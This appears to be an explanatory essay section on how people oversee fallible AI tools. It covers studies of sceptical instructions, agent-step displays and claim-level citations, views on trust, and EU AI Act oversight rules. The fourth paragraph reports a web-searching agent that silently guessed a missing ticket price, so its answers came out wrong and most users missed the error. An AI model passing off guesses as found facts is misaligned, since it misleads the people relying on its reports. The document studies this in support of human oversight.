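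**Telling people to be sceptical.** In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people sort 216 images into two categories, first alone and then, in a later session, with advice from a simulated AI. Some sorted geometric shapes, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. The advice was about 90% accurate at the start and the end, but fell as low as 45% in the middle. The researchers told one group that the AI was generally good and that they should use it. They advised the other group to use it cautiously and decide for themselves when to rely on it.

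The sceptical instruction didn't help. Peters and Scharlau measured how well people told the two categories apart, on a scale where 0 means guessing. The AI's advice raised the average score by 0.89 in the first group and 0.85 in the sceptical group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A clearer difference was that the sceptical group gained less from correct advice. Wrong advice hurt both groups about equally.

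So the instruction seems to have slightly hurt people's results and hardly protected them. It may have been too weak, since people received it only once, before they started, and both groups accepted about 77% of the advice. The result also varied across the four versions of the experiment, and the sceptical group did better in one of them. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work as showing that simple disclaimers can be effective if they stay on the screen. Even so, a manager who only tells her staff to "be careful with the AI" shouldn't expect that to help much.

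**Showing how the AI reached its answer.** In February 2026, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reported three 12-person studies of displays for a web-searching agent. In the first, people used the agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it, but only three people noticed.

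The second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text and citations, and 65% with a list of the answer's assumptions and the requirements it had to meet. Each summary came with different tasks, which may account for some of the difference. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart of sensible steps may reassure people even when the agent has carried out one of them badly.

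For the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to a more detailed display. People judged 77% of answers correctly with it and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference of two answers out of 48. When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the ordinary one. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside each requirement contributed to the higher confidence. Still, the list of assumptions is worth copying. If the contract tool printed "assumes that the March amendment is the latest one", a checker would know what to look up.

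Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked 26 NASA researchers to edit AI-written text about four papers on missions to Mars. Each researcher did one task with ordinary citations and another with a display that split the AI's answers into separate claims and marked those without support in the papers. Their trust in the AI averaged 4.22 out of 7 with the citations and 3.68 with the separate claims, but they made similarly few changes to the AI's text in both cases.

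Keeping the text wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the study measured how many words people changed, not whether they kept the right ones. People also found the new display harder to use, and the researchers had asked them to aim for about 20 minutes per task. The result fits Passi and Singh's argument that people can act on their doubts only if they have time to.

### What each philosophical position would change

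None of the philosophical positions changes the numbers in the checking rule. They differ about what else the office should do.

Someone who agrees with Ryan or Hawley that only agents with commitments can be trusted would want a named person to be responsible for each step. The vendor should commit to announcing updates and publishing its error rates, and the manager should commit to giving the checkers enough time. If a wrong notice period costs a client money, somebody in the office owes the client an apology, even if the tool made the mistake.

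Planted errors test the people who check the tool's summaries, and those people, unlike the tool, can be wronged. A checker who discovered that her manager had been secretly testing her could reasonably feel betrayed. The manager can avoid this by telling everyone that some summaries contain planted errors, without saying which. Similar tests work in airport screening even though the screeners know about them.

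On Nguyen's account, only some people could stop wondering whether the tool is right. The employee who copies billing addresses can, as long as a colleague checks samples of them, but whoever checks the penalty clauses can't. Someone who works alone should schedule the sample checks and do them even when she has no doubts. Nguyen would also ask how the tool changes what people notice. If its summaries have no line for clauses about cutting off a client's heating, staff may stop thinking about such clauses, and measuring the error rate won't detect this.

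Those who think reliable performance is enough would follow the procedure as it stands, perhaps with more kinds of evidence. Durán and Formanek's approach suggests a robustness test, where staff give the tool the same contract in a different layout and check whether it returns the same dates. On Ferrario's view, the procedure would also measure the office's trust, because people who trust a tool can monitor it less. An office that checks every penalty clause but only one billing address in ten trusts the tool much more with addresses.

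Zanotti and colleagues would add conditions that error rates don't measure, such as whether the vendor keeps the contracts confidential. Véliz and Semler disagree about whether moral agency requires feeling, but this wouldn't affect the procedure for a tool like this one, since both agree that it isn't a moral agent.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses "automation bias", the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a company that provides a high-risk AI system must supply it in a way that enables the people overseeing it to remain aware of this tendency, understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it.

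This duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are products such as medical devices and lifts, or safety components of such products. Most systems on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their makers change the design significantly.

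Even then, the duty probably wouldn't cover the contract tool. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) includes recruitment, credit checks, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement among the high-risk uses. Summarising supplier contracts isn't one of them, but the office could be covered if it used the same model to choose between job applicants. Whatever the risk, organisations in the EU that use AI already have a more modest duty to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The 2026 regulation softened this from a duty to ensure that literacy.

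*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and so doesn't adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias. If, as the experiments suggest, telling people to be sceptical barely changes what they do, making them aware of automation bias may not change much either. An employer could meet an awareness requirement with a training video and still leave its staff 30 seconds for each decision.

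The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces. With some exceptions, such as certain police and border uses, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each person catches 80% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 96%. The gain is smaller if both tend to miss the same difficult cases. The checking rule can also show when a second check is worthwhile in an office. Even if the two checkers' misses are unrelated, the second adds only 16 percentage points to the share of errors caught, so a second check that costs £10 on a penalty clause worth £5,000 pays for itself only if the tool gets more than 1.25% of such clauses wrong.
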